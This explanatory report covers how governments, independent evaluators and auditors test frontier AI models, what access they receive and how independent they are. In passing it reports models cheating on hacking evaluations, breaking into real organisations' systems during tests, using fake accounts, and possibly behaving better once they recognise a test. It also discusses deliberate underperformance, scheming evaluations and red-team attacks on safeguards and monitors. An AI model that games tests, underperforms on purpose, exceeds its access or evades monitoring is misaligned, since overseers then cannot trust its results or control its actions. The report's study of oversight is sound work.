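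The activity began on 25 July, and the institute noticed it on 28 July, when general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. The institute stopped all the runs within an hour. Nobody had been watching the agents in real time. UK AISI is now adding real-time monitoring and will require testers to justify internet access. OpenAI plans to give outside testers recommended security controls for high-risk tests.

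Testers have to make some tests less realistic, because an agent with no filters and an open internet connection can cause the harm the test is meant to help prevent. A tester could, for example, copy selected websites into a closed network, which would be much safer.

### What a government can add

Government testers can draw on nuclear weapons laboratories, which companies can't hire the way they hire biologists and hackers. In November 2024, the American institute set up Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS. Its first members included the Defense Department (with the National Security Agency), the Energy Department (with ten national laboratories), Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than 10 agencies were taking part, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The agencies jointly develop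 tests and run red-teaming exercises on subjects such as nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, hacking and critical infrastructure.

If a model gives a detailed answer about how to build a nuclear device, the developer's staff may be unable to tell whether it is right, because the information needed to check it is secret. A weapons scientist with the right clearance can tell whether the design would work. UK AISI regards this ability to bring in national security information as unique to state-backed testers.

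In the o1 test, specialists from the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency read the records of the model's hacking attempts. They gave opinions on how realistic the tasks were and on what the model could do in a real operation, which a 45% success rate on practice challenges doesn't show.

A government can also prepare for models it can't control. UK AISI tracks AI hacking skills partly to help the government plan, and works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which publishes advice for businesses. Around the middle of 2026, the institute found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Testing a closed model may therefore give a country a few months' warning before criminals can run something similar on their own computers.

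### How the two institutes differ

| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | NIST, part of the Department of Commerce | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| Developers with agreements | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Cohere, Microsoft |
| Early public funding | Up to $10 million in 2024 | £100 million for its predecessor in 2023 |
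| Help from other agencies | More than 10, through TRAINS | National Cyber Security Centre, among others |
| Published results | Some detailed evaluations, and a total for the rest | Frequent posts with scores, and a report on trends |

The funding figures cover different periods and neither is a current budget, but they suggest that Britain started with a much larger commitment. The American centre can also use laboratories and specialists that other departments pay for, which makes staff numbers hard to compare as well. UK AISI had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024.

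Neither institute has the legal power to approve or block a release. The United States has a separate classified process under Executive Order 14409, but CAISI's agreements remain voluntary.

The institutes differ most clearly in what they publish. UK AISI regularly releases scores and describes the limits of its tests, and it has published a long account of its worst mistake. It began testing frontier models in November 2023 and released its first public analysis of trends across those tests, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, two years later. NIST announced that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations but did not list the models or the results.

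The two still work together. In July 2026, they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in hacking ability.

### Too small, too narrow and too secret?

Small public institutes may not be able to keep up with the companies. UK AISI had only two cyber ranges in May 2026, and a single model had already completed both. In July it reported that models had cheated in all of its hacking evaluations, so staff have to check high scores as well as low ones. Testing is also becoming more expensive because recent models keep improving when they have more tokens to work with, and an institute that can't afford long runs will underestimate what they can do.

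Sharing tools reduces the cost of testing. UK AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and the American institute used it to test o1's hacking abilities. UK AISI has also released a program that ends a test once the estimate is precise enough, which saves computing power for less certain results. A government also doesn't need to repeat all the developer's tests. It could leave general benchmarks to the company and concentrate on questions that require secret knowledge.

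Most other countries would struggle to do even that. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries and found that most were better prepared in their institutions than in technical evaluation and verification. These countries may have to rely on American and British test results, if they can get access to them.

The scope of American testing has also narrowed. In 2024, NIST described the agreements as research on capabilities and safety risks across a range of areas, but in 2026 it emphasised national security and the state of international competition. A test for weapons and hacking wouldn't reveal whether a model gives dangerous medical advice or steers Black families away from certain neighbourhoods.

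The best reason for CAISI to put national security first is that scarce government specialists should do what nobody else can. A university or a charity can test a model for housing discrimination but can't check a warhead design. But other harms may still go untested before release. UK AISI has kept a broader programme despite its change of name, including studies of whether chatbots misinform voters, how AI persuades people and why models flatter their users.

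If government testers don't publish their results, a company can gain credibility from a test that found serious problems, because outsiders know only that the test took place. This makes withholding results harder to defend, even though there are good reasons to keep dangerous details secret and companies might share fewer unreleased models if they expected every weakness to become public.

An institute could withhold the dangerous details but publish which version it tested, how long it tested it, which safeguards were switched off and whether the developer fixed the problems it found. The 2024 reports partly did this. UK AISI withheld its biology results, but readers knew that it had tested for biological risks.

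## Who are the independent testers, and what are they allowed to see?

Companies also give a few outside organisations early access to their models. What these testers can conclude depends largely on what the company shows them. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let some of these testers work inside the companies' offices.

### The main testers

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit that studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. It started by measuring what agents can do on a computer. More recently, it has also studied whether agents might take actions no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain them. Its assessments go back to GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* also lists tests of DeepSeek and Qwen models done without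 company involvement, which is possible because both Chinese developers publish their models' weights.

Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers. Its *Scheming research* reports testing GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, and comparing it with recent OpenAI models and pre-release checkpoints. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, studies behaviour such as manipulation and makes software for analysing what agents do.

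Other testers specialise in biology or hacking. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveyed AI companies, that METR, Apollo and the security firm Pattern Labs had tested early versions of its o3 model. OpenAI also arranged outside tests of GPT-5's hacking ability and of whether the model's plans for laboratory work were feasible. Anthropic uses SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks.

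### What each kind of access can show

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: the model, information about it, and time. Access to the model matters, for example, when a tester wants to know whether Wren, the invented coding assistant, can break into a practice network.

If the tester has only the public version, Wren refuses the request. The tester learns that an ordinary customer who asks this way gets no answer, but can't tell whether Wren lacks the skill or a safeguard blocked the answer. Limits on the number of requests may also leave too few attempts for a reliable result, and Wren is already on sale by this point.

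Before release, the developer can give the tester a helpful-only version with the filters off. Suppose Wren now breaks into the network in 6 of 20 attempts, so it clearly has the skill. If it had failed all 20 times, the tester would know much less, because a better prompt might have worked.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a tester who can read it may discover why an attempt failed. Better tools might raise Wren's score if it misread an error message, but if it failed on purpose, the score doesn't measure its ability. Charnock and colleagues still call access to this reasoning "black-box" access, because the tester sees only what the model writes, not its internal workings.

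"Grey-box" access adds some of those workings, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. Say Wren has a 1 in 1,000 chance of answering "yes" when someone asks whether it would hide a mistake from its user. A tester who asks 1,000 times will never see a "yes" with probability

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

A tester who can see the probabilities could read off the 0.001 after asking once. This works best for short answers that the model gives immediately. If Wren reasons first, the probability depends on the reasoning, so the tester still has to repeat the question.

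Grey-box access also includes fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on the tester's own examples. If Wren's score jumps after a handful of examples, the model probably already had the skill but wasn't using it. Fine-tuning therefore gives a better estimate of the most a model can do. It is particularly relevant if customers will also be able to fine-tune the model.

A tester with "white-box" access can examine and change the model's internal activity. This can uncover behaviour that questions alone would miss, including deliberate underperformance. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried this on a closed model.

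#### Documents, staff and time

Testers can't answer some questions about the company through access to the model alone, such as whether the developer rewarded Wren for guessing passwords during training, or whether its own tests gave a worse result than the one it published. To review an Anthropic report on sabotage, METR (2025) received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. Documents from before the review are probably the best evidence of the three, because nobody wrote them with the reviewer in mind.

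Charnock and colleagues combine the three parts into access levels (AL):

| Level | The model | Information | Time | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including checkpoints, versions without safeguards, and reasoning | Topics in the training data, a list of safeguards, and basic statements about the company's own tests | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
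| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, word probabilities and the filters' responses | Adds a detailed account of how the company ran its tests | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Adds full white-box access | Adds full internal reports, transcripts and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | Release decisions that depend on the result |

The 20 days come from the EU's code of practice, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues think that testers with three weeks or less usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they can't design new tests or rerun the ones that failed. More time can't replace deeper access, though, because a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour may be very hard to find from the outside.

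### Auditing the company as well as the model

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose something broader than testing. Their auditor would use confidential information to verify a company's claims about safety and security, and would also judge its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. An audit would cover four kinds of risk:

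- deliberate misuse
- unintended behaviour by the model
- theft of models or user data
- social effects such as addiction to AI

Suppose a company says it monitors every agent its staff use. Testing how the agents behave can't confirm this, but an auditor could compare the company's records of computing jobs with its monitoring logs. If the job records show 500 agents and the logs show only 460, the claim is false, even if all 500 behaved perfectly.

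METR's *Updates* describes a three-week exercise in which one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses.

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit justifies, whereas Charnock's levels describe what a tester receives. At higher AALs, the auditor relies less on what the company provides and examines the whole organisation, rather than mostly drawing conclusions about a particular system. An AAL-4 audit could rule out significant deception by the company.

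AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for all frontier developers. They want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 impossible for now, for technical and organisational reasons, so no auditor can yet promise that a company isn't hiding something important.

They also want audit findings to lapse when the facts behind them change, as they did when Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filters.

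Several people who wrote the proposal work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would probably get more work if companies adopted it. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, raises a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She thinks talk of "auditing" is premature because companies rarely make structured claims about risk that someone could cleanly verify or disprove. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Without an equivalent of the accounting rules that financial auditors rely on, an AI auditor would have to make up many of the rules during the audit.

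Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests, as a partial solution, that developers state their safety claims and let evaluators try to disprove them. This works better for some claims than for others. A single clear case would disprove the claim that a company's models have never tried to undermine its safeguards, although no number of harmless transcripts could prove it. It is harder to say what would disprove the claim that training didn't encourage such behaviour.

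### Moving in with the developers

Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late for some risks, because companies use their models internally long before they sell them. It cites a 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose during development, well before a final test would have taken place.

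In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. On 15 October, the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR this access. Six METR staff received company equipment and desks and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic can require the evaluators to redact some sensitive findings but can't veto their reports.

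OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Besides METR, Apollo and Transluce, it chose Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Each has a specific assignment:

| Assessor | What it examines | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and how the company manages them | Internal tools and information, much as an employee would |
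| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, and researchers who can explain them |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models with their reasoning, selected tests and many old transcripts |
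| Goodfire at OpenAI | Problems that arise during training | The models' internal activity |

Goodfire's work involves more access than any outside group had in January, as far as Charnock and colleagues knew. But its main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares it to contract work.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December. It can request more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by Transluce, states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's.

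Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements, which OpenAI made voluntarily, but points out that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to match Anthropic's pledge. OpenAI has not yet done so, though this may change, as Transluce expects to return in early 2027 with broader access.

#### What the public will learn

Both companies let evaluators write their own conclusions, and both can remove confidential details. OpenAI can also ask its evaluators to delay publication. A delay is reasonable if a report describes a weakness that OpenAI still has to fix, but a long delay could keep the findings from customers until a newer model has replaced the one in the report.

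OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, but OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo can't find the logs, Apollo can only report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and describe how this limits its conclusions.

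Transluce has a stricter limit. It will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. If it found a serious problem in one, it could tell OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report.

METR has broader access at Anthropic, but redactions limited what it could publish in its first results there. On 5 November it published its estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to share its main conclusions and listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know that something is missing but still have to trust METR's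 judgement of it.

### Why companies hold things back

Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This concern applies especially to METR because it works with Anthropic and OpenAI at the same time. An evaluator who never leaks a document may still learn which methods work at one company and find it hard to forget them at the next.

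Deeper access also creates security risks. A malicious evaluator could use a model without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. Someone with access to word probabilities can sometimes work out a model's size and design, and someone with white-box access might be able to reconstruct its weights. Test transcripts can contain dangerous instructions.

Attackers also target the testers. In March 2026 they stole a METR access key for public models, and in May they tried to reach internal data through a part of METR's system that it had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. It already sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename (METR, 2026).

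Charnock and colleagues believe companies can manage most of these risks. A company can let evaluators study a model's internal activity through a controlled connection, so the weights never leave its servers. It can also have them read documents on site, or give them accounts that expire. These measures take staff time, but the researchers think leading developers could offer AL2 access now.

Trade secrets are harder to deal with, because the same fact can be both commercially valuable and embarrassing. A company might promise to spend a fifth of its computing power on safety research, then spend only a twentieth. It would have a legitimate reason to redact the figure, since competitors would like to know it, but the redaction would also hide the broken promise. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and sometimes to a regulator. The regulator would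 be the better check, since the board may share the company's interest in keeping the figure secret.

### How independent are the testers?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it isn't, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the people it evaluates and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges thinks many of METR's staff would have to withdraw under the rules for financial auditors.

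METR has published harsh criticism of Anthropic's risk reporting. This is good evidence that it will say unwelcome things, though it hasn't yet had to do so when its findings might stop a major release. METR has made compromises to get access. Four companies shared their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with them shaped the process. One term let a company drop out without METR disclosing it. METR (2026) told its supporters that, in return, it got enough information to put a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

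#### Who pays?

METR is funded mostly by donations and takes no money from AI companies or from donors who work at the leading ones. It does accept large amounts of free model use, which it needs for its research. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI for the pilot either, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

Anthropic has a very different arrangement with Accenture, a consulting firm it hired in September 2026 to test models and safeguards from inside Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and that Accenture uses Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on a larger scale than any other customer. Accenture therefore has two commercial reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

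According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. If companies need many more evaluators quickly, they may have to provide most of the money themselves.

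Anthropic said it would prefer pooled or government funding for evaluators, but neither exists yet on the necessary scale. In a pooled system, every developer could pay into a fund that a separate body uses to hire evaluators and assign them to companies. An evaluator who wrote a harsh report then wouldn't lose a client.

#### Who chooses, and who can say no?

At present, the developer chooses its testers. OpenAI also has to approve the individual Transluce staff who will work there, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is sensible, but a company could also use it to keep out a known critic. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties, and a waiting period for people who move between auditors and developers.

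They also propose accrediting auditors, with an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit companies listed on American stock markets. This body could withdraw accreditation for poor work, giving auditors a reason not to favour their clients. Accreditation could also establish whether auditors are competent. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has stressed that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

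Public funding could make testers depend less on companies but more on politicians. UK AISI is already among METR's donors, and METR earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. A government that wanted its country's models on the market quickly could cut a critical tester's budget, so several sources of money are probably safer than one. Even funded and accredited testers would need a law, or a contract that the company couldn't cancel after a bad report, to have a right to enter an unwilling company.

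## How does outside verification differ from a company's own red-teaming?

A company's red team attacks the company's model so that colleagues can fix the flaws it finds. Outside testers may use the same techniques, but their results can also help people outside the company decide whether to believe it. Agreements vary, and this table shows the usual arrangements.

| | Company red-teaming | Government testing | Third-party audit |
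|---|---|---|---|
| Question asked | How can we make this model or its safeguards fail? | What could this model do to national security or public safety? | Are the company's claims true, and does its evidence support them? |
| Requirement checked | The company's own thresholds, if any | Usually none, as testers report measurements | The company's claims and policies, and any relevant law or standard |
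| Who chooses the tests | The company | The government body, within its agreement | The auditor, within a scope agreed with the company |
| Access | Everything, including weights and training records | Often versions without safeguards, and sometimes details of the safeguards | Anything from ordinary use of the model to internal documents and staff |
| Time | Throughout development | From under a week to several months | From days to several months |
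| Expertise | Close knowledge of the model, plus hired specialists | Weapons, intelligence and other secret subjects | Testing methods and the weighing of evidence |
| What the public sees | What the company puts in its system card | Some scores and reports, sometimes only the fact of a test | The auditor's report, often after redactions by the company |
| After a bad result | The company can fix the problem, or delay or limit the release | Testers tell the company, which decides what to do | The auditor can publish its disagreement, but the company still decides |

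A company's own employee can verify a claim, for example by comparing test records with the company's written policy. The employee may well be right, but a sceptical customer can't tell whether the company would have published the answer if it had been different.

### One claim, three testers

Suppose the developer of Wren, the invented coding assistant, announces that a new version "is below our cyber threshold". Under the developer's policy, a model reaches the threshold if it breaks into a practice network in at least half of its attempts, with safeguards off and ten hours per attempt.

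The company's own team builds the network, spends a month improving the prompts and tools, and runs 100 attempts. Wren succeeds in 30. If its true success rate were 50%, it would do this badly in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tests, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The company can conclude that Wren is below the threshold on this network, with the best set-up its staff could find. The company's red team also failed to get past Wren's filters, but that is irrelevant to the claim because the threshold applies with the filters off.

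Government testers get the same version for two weeks. They build a different network, modelled on hospital break-ins described in classified reports. Wren succeeds in 11 of 20 attempts, or 55%. With so few attempts, the 95% range runs from about 34% to 74%, so the testers can't establish that Wren's true rate on their network is above half. They also haven't disproved the company's claim, which was about another network. But they can warn hospitals and tell the company that its threshold may be a poor guide to what criminals could do.

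An auditor may not need to run Wren at all. This one reads the company's logs and discovers that a server fault cut short 40 of the 100 attempts, and that the scoring program counted all 40 as failures. Of the 60 attempts that ran properly, 30 succeeded, which is exactly half. The interrupted attempts might have gone either way. If all 40 would have failed, the true score is 30%, and if all 40 would have succeeded, it is

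(30 + 40) / 100 = 70%.

The auditor can therefore conclude that the company's evidence doesn't support its claim, but not that the claim is false, so the company has to repeat the test.

The auditor should also check which version of its thresholds the company used, since companies revise them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

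### Do outsiders find what companies miss?

Outside verification differs from a company's own red-teaming at least sometimes. The best-documented cases come from 2025, when CAISI and UK AISI worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to find weaknesses in the companies' safeguards.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI had early access to the product and then red-teamed the released version. CAISI found two new security flaws that, under certain conditions, could have let a sophisticated attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report.

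CAISI's staff at first thought that attackers couldn't exploit these flaws, but after more work they developed an attack that succeeded about half the time. A shorter test might have ended with the mistaken conclusion. OpenAI had already released the affected product, so neither its own checks nor CAISI's early access had caught the flaws in time.

UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025 until after the release of GPT-5 in August. It submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities. OpenAI responded by changing parts of the product, correcting how it enforced its policies and retraining some of its filters, and the institute then tested again. By the end, it considered the safeguards substantially stronger, and attacks that got past all of them required advanced techniques and set off many warnings.

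US CAISI and UK AISI tested several early versions of the filters for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that they found weaknesses both before and after deployment. Anthropic fixed some of these individually. In one case, it redesigned the safeguards because fixing that one weakness would not have stopped other attacks of the same type.

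These cases don't show that the government teams were better at red-teaming than the companies. The testers had advantages that an attacker wouldn't have. OpenAI let them read the reasoning of its safety monitors and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. It says some of the failures they found would have been much harder to find without this help. OpenAI also reports more than 5,000 hours of other testing, by its own staff and outsiders, but doesn't say how many flaws that testing found.

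Most of the public evidence about outside verification also comes from the companies. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits CAISI's research with concrete security improvements, but it is only a few paragraphs long and refers readers to the companies' posts for details.

#### Preparing for a reviewer

Preparing for outside review may also lead a company to find problems itself. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during hacking tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, the company found a set that the scan had missed. It included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

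Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected 9.2 million of them, which Claude examined more closely. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. METR didn't discover the fourth incident, but Anthropic might have taken longer to find it without the review.

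An outside partner, which had built all four tests, also contributed to the problem. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the real internet. UK AISI's incident with Mythos 5 also began with a poorly controlled test, so a company can't assume that an outside tester's set-up is sound.

Sometimes outside testers and the company agree on what happened but disagree about why. UK AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they compared after that incident. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they could tell they were in a test. If the models could tell, their better scores are much less reassuring. A company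 that tested alone might have published only the explanation it preferred.

### What METR made of Anthropic's risk report

In its August report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low because its models were unlikely to be very good at acting covertly and the misbehaviour it already knew about was unlikely to cause great harm. It also thought it very unlikely that a model had severe misalignment that affected its behaviour everywhere without anyone noticing. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thought its safeguards had a reasonable chance of preventing a catastrophe.

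In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed in October that the risk had probably been low in July, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. This makes their agreement less reassuring, because limited capability offers less protection as models get stronger, and Anthropic has released two stronger versions of Mythos since July.

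The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, under an arrangement that predated METR's employee-like access. Reviewers who see only a report can notice when a conclusion doesn't follow from the evidence, but they can't easily discover evidence the company left out. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing. METR changed some wording in response to the company's comments but didn't change its conclusions.

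METR had raised similar doubts before. In March, METR (2026) questioned whether Anthropic's alignment tests of Opus 4.6 were sensitive enough, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. In May, METR (2026) found that the conclusion about automated AI research in Anthropic's February report wasn't adequately supported, and said it expected changes to the public version.

METR had much more access, including to extensive private data, when it reviewed the same topic in the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by 15 July. The extra access still left some questions unresolved. In its related study of research speed at Anthropic, METR noted that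 much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

### When an outside test adds little

In June 2026, METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated could solve. It still misread subtle instructions at times and made poor choices in an open-ended research task. METR wanted a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, but the tasks weren't hard enough to provide one.

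METR (2026) concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on what it knew about earlier models and on a little additional evidence from Anthropic. METR said it would need more time, more tests and more information from the developer to make a more confident assessment. A company could truthfully say that METR had evaluated the model before release, but the evaluation alone couldn't have justified a claim that the model was below a threshold.

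For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, and METR interviewed a member of the Anthropic team that studies AI's research abilities. METR ran only a few tests of its own and describes the information from Anthropic as one of its main sources (METR, 2026). If Anthropic had run some of those benchmarks badly, as Wren's developer did, METR would probably have repeated the error.

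Short access makes it easier to miss things. Suppose a team has a 5% chance of finding a particular weakness on each working day. Its chance of finding it within *d* days is

1 − 0.95ᵈ.

This gives 23% after 5 days, 64% after 20 and 95% after 60. Real teams don't work at such a steady rate, because they often spend the first days getting the model to run. A report that a team found nothing in a week is therefore weak evidence that there was nothing to find. Charnock and colleagues point out that more time also helps testers avoid overestimating a model's dangerous abilities, because they can rerun surprising results.

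### Why there is no success rate for outside testing

The published cases can't show what share of serious flaws a company's own testing misses, or how many of those an outsider would catch.

Companies choose what to disclose. OpenAI and Anthropic published their 2025 accounts after working on the flaws, and both present the work as a success. The public may never learn of a flaw that a company found and quietly fixed, or of an outside test that found nothing new. Both omissions make outsiders look better than they are compared with the company's own staff. A company may also redact or withhold an embarrassing finding by outsiders, which has the opposite effect. Nobody outside the companies knows the net effect of these omissions.

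Flaws that everyone missed don't appear in the record either. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report that its chemical and biological filters had a gap for eleven months before the company noticed. A count of known flaws made during those months would have left out the gap.

None of the published cases is a controlled comparison. For that, an internal and an external team could test the same version for the same time, without seeing each other's results. Suppose the company's team finds 20 flaws, the outside team finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The company's team found 10 of the outsiders' 15, or two thirds. If it found about two thirds of all flaws, the total is roughly

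20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

The two teams together found 25 flaws, so about 5 would remain. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations, by marking the animals in one catch and counting how many reappear in a second. It assumes the two catches are independent and every animal is equally easy to catch. Some flaws are much easier to find than others, so both teams would tend to find the easy ones, and the true number remaining would probably be higher than 5.

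In the 2025 projects, however, Anthropic gave government testers a list of known vulnerabilities, so the testers had good reason to look for others. This was sensible if the aim was to find new flaws, but it makes the overlap between the teams' findings little help in estimating how many flaws remained.

The nearest thing to a comparison is a case in which internal and outside reviewers assessed the same argument about risk. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk of Anthropic's deployed models taking actions that contributed to a later catastrophe was very low but not negligible. Two colleagues reviewed the report internally, and METR reviewed it from outside and agreed with the conclusion. METR explains that both the report and its own review went through several revisions as the two sides exchanged drafts and evidence. The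 final texts therefore don't show what each reviewer would have found alone.

### Should testers help the companies they check?

Anthropic argues for working with government testers on the grounds that different testers find different problems. Its public bug bounties, which reward people for reporting flaws, bring in many varied reports, while specialist teams can find subtler weaknesses that take deep technical knowledge to spot. The company gave government testers models ranging from unprotected to fully safeguarded, along with design documents and live scores from its filters. At critical times, the company and the testers communicated daily.

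The company's own staff are usually best placed to fix a flaw, and an outside tester who explains it to them directly can check the fix soon afterwards. If the tester withheld its findings until release day, customers would be exposed for longer. UK AISI says its joint work is meant to improve governments' understanding of AI risks and to help leading developers strengthen their systems.

The second aim can interfere with the first. A tester who has spent three months helping to improve a filter has a stake in its success. For the same reason, a financial auditor who helped design a company's accounts wouldn't normally be the right person to approve them. When OpenAI reports that UK AISI found its safeguards substantially stronger, it is citing people who helped strengthen them. Their judgement may still be correct, and they had unusually good evidence for it.

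Testers who depend on a company's documents may also adopt its assumptions. If Wren's developer says criminals will attack its filter in three ways, the testers might test only those three. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set their own criteria, so they do more than confirm the company's chosen methods. They also warn that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use private information. They would let a company correct factual errors in a draft, but not influence the conclusions.

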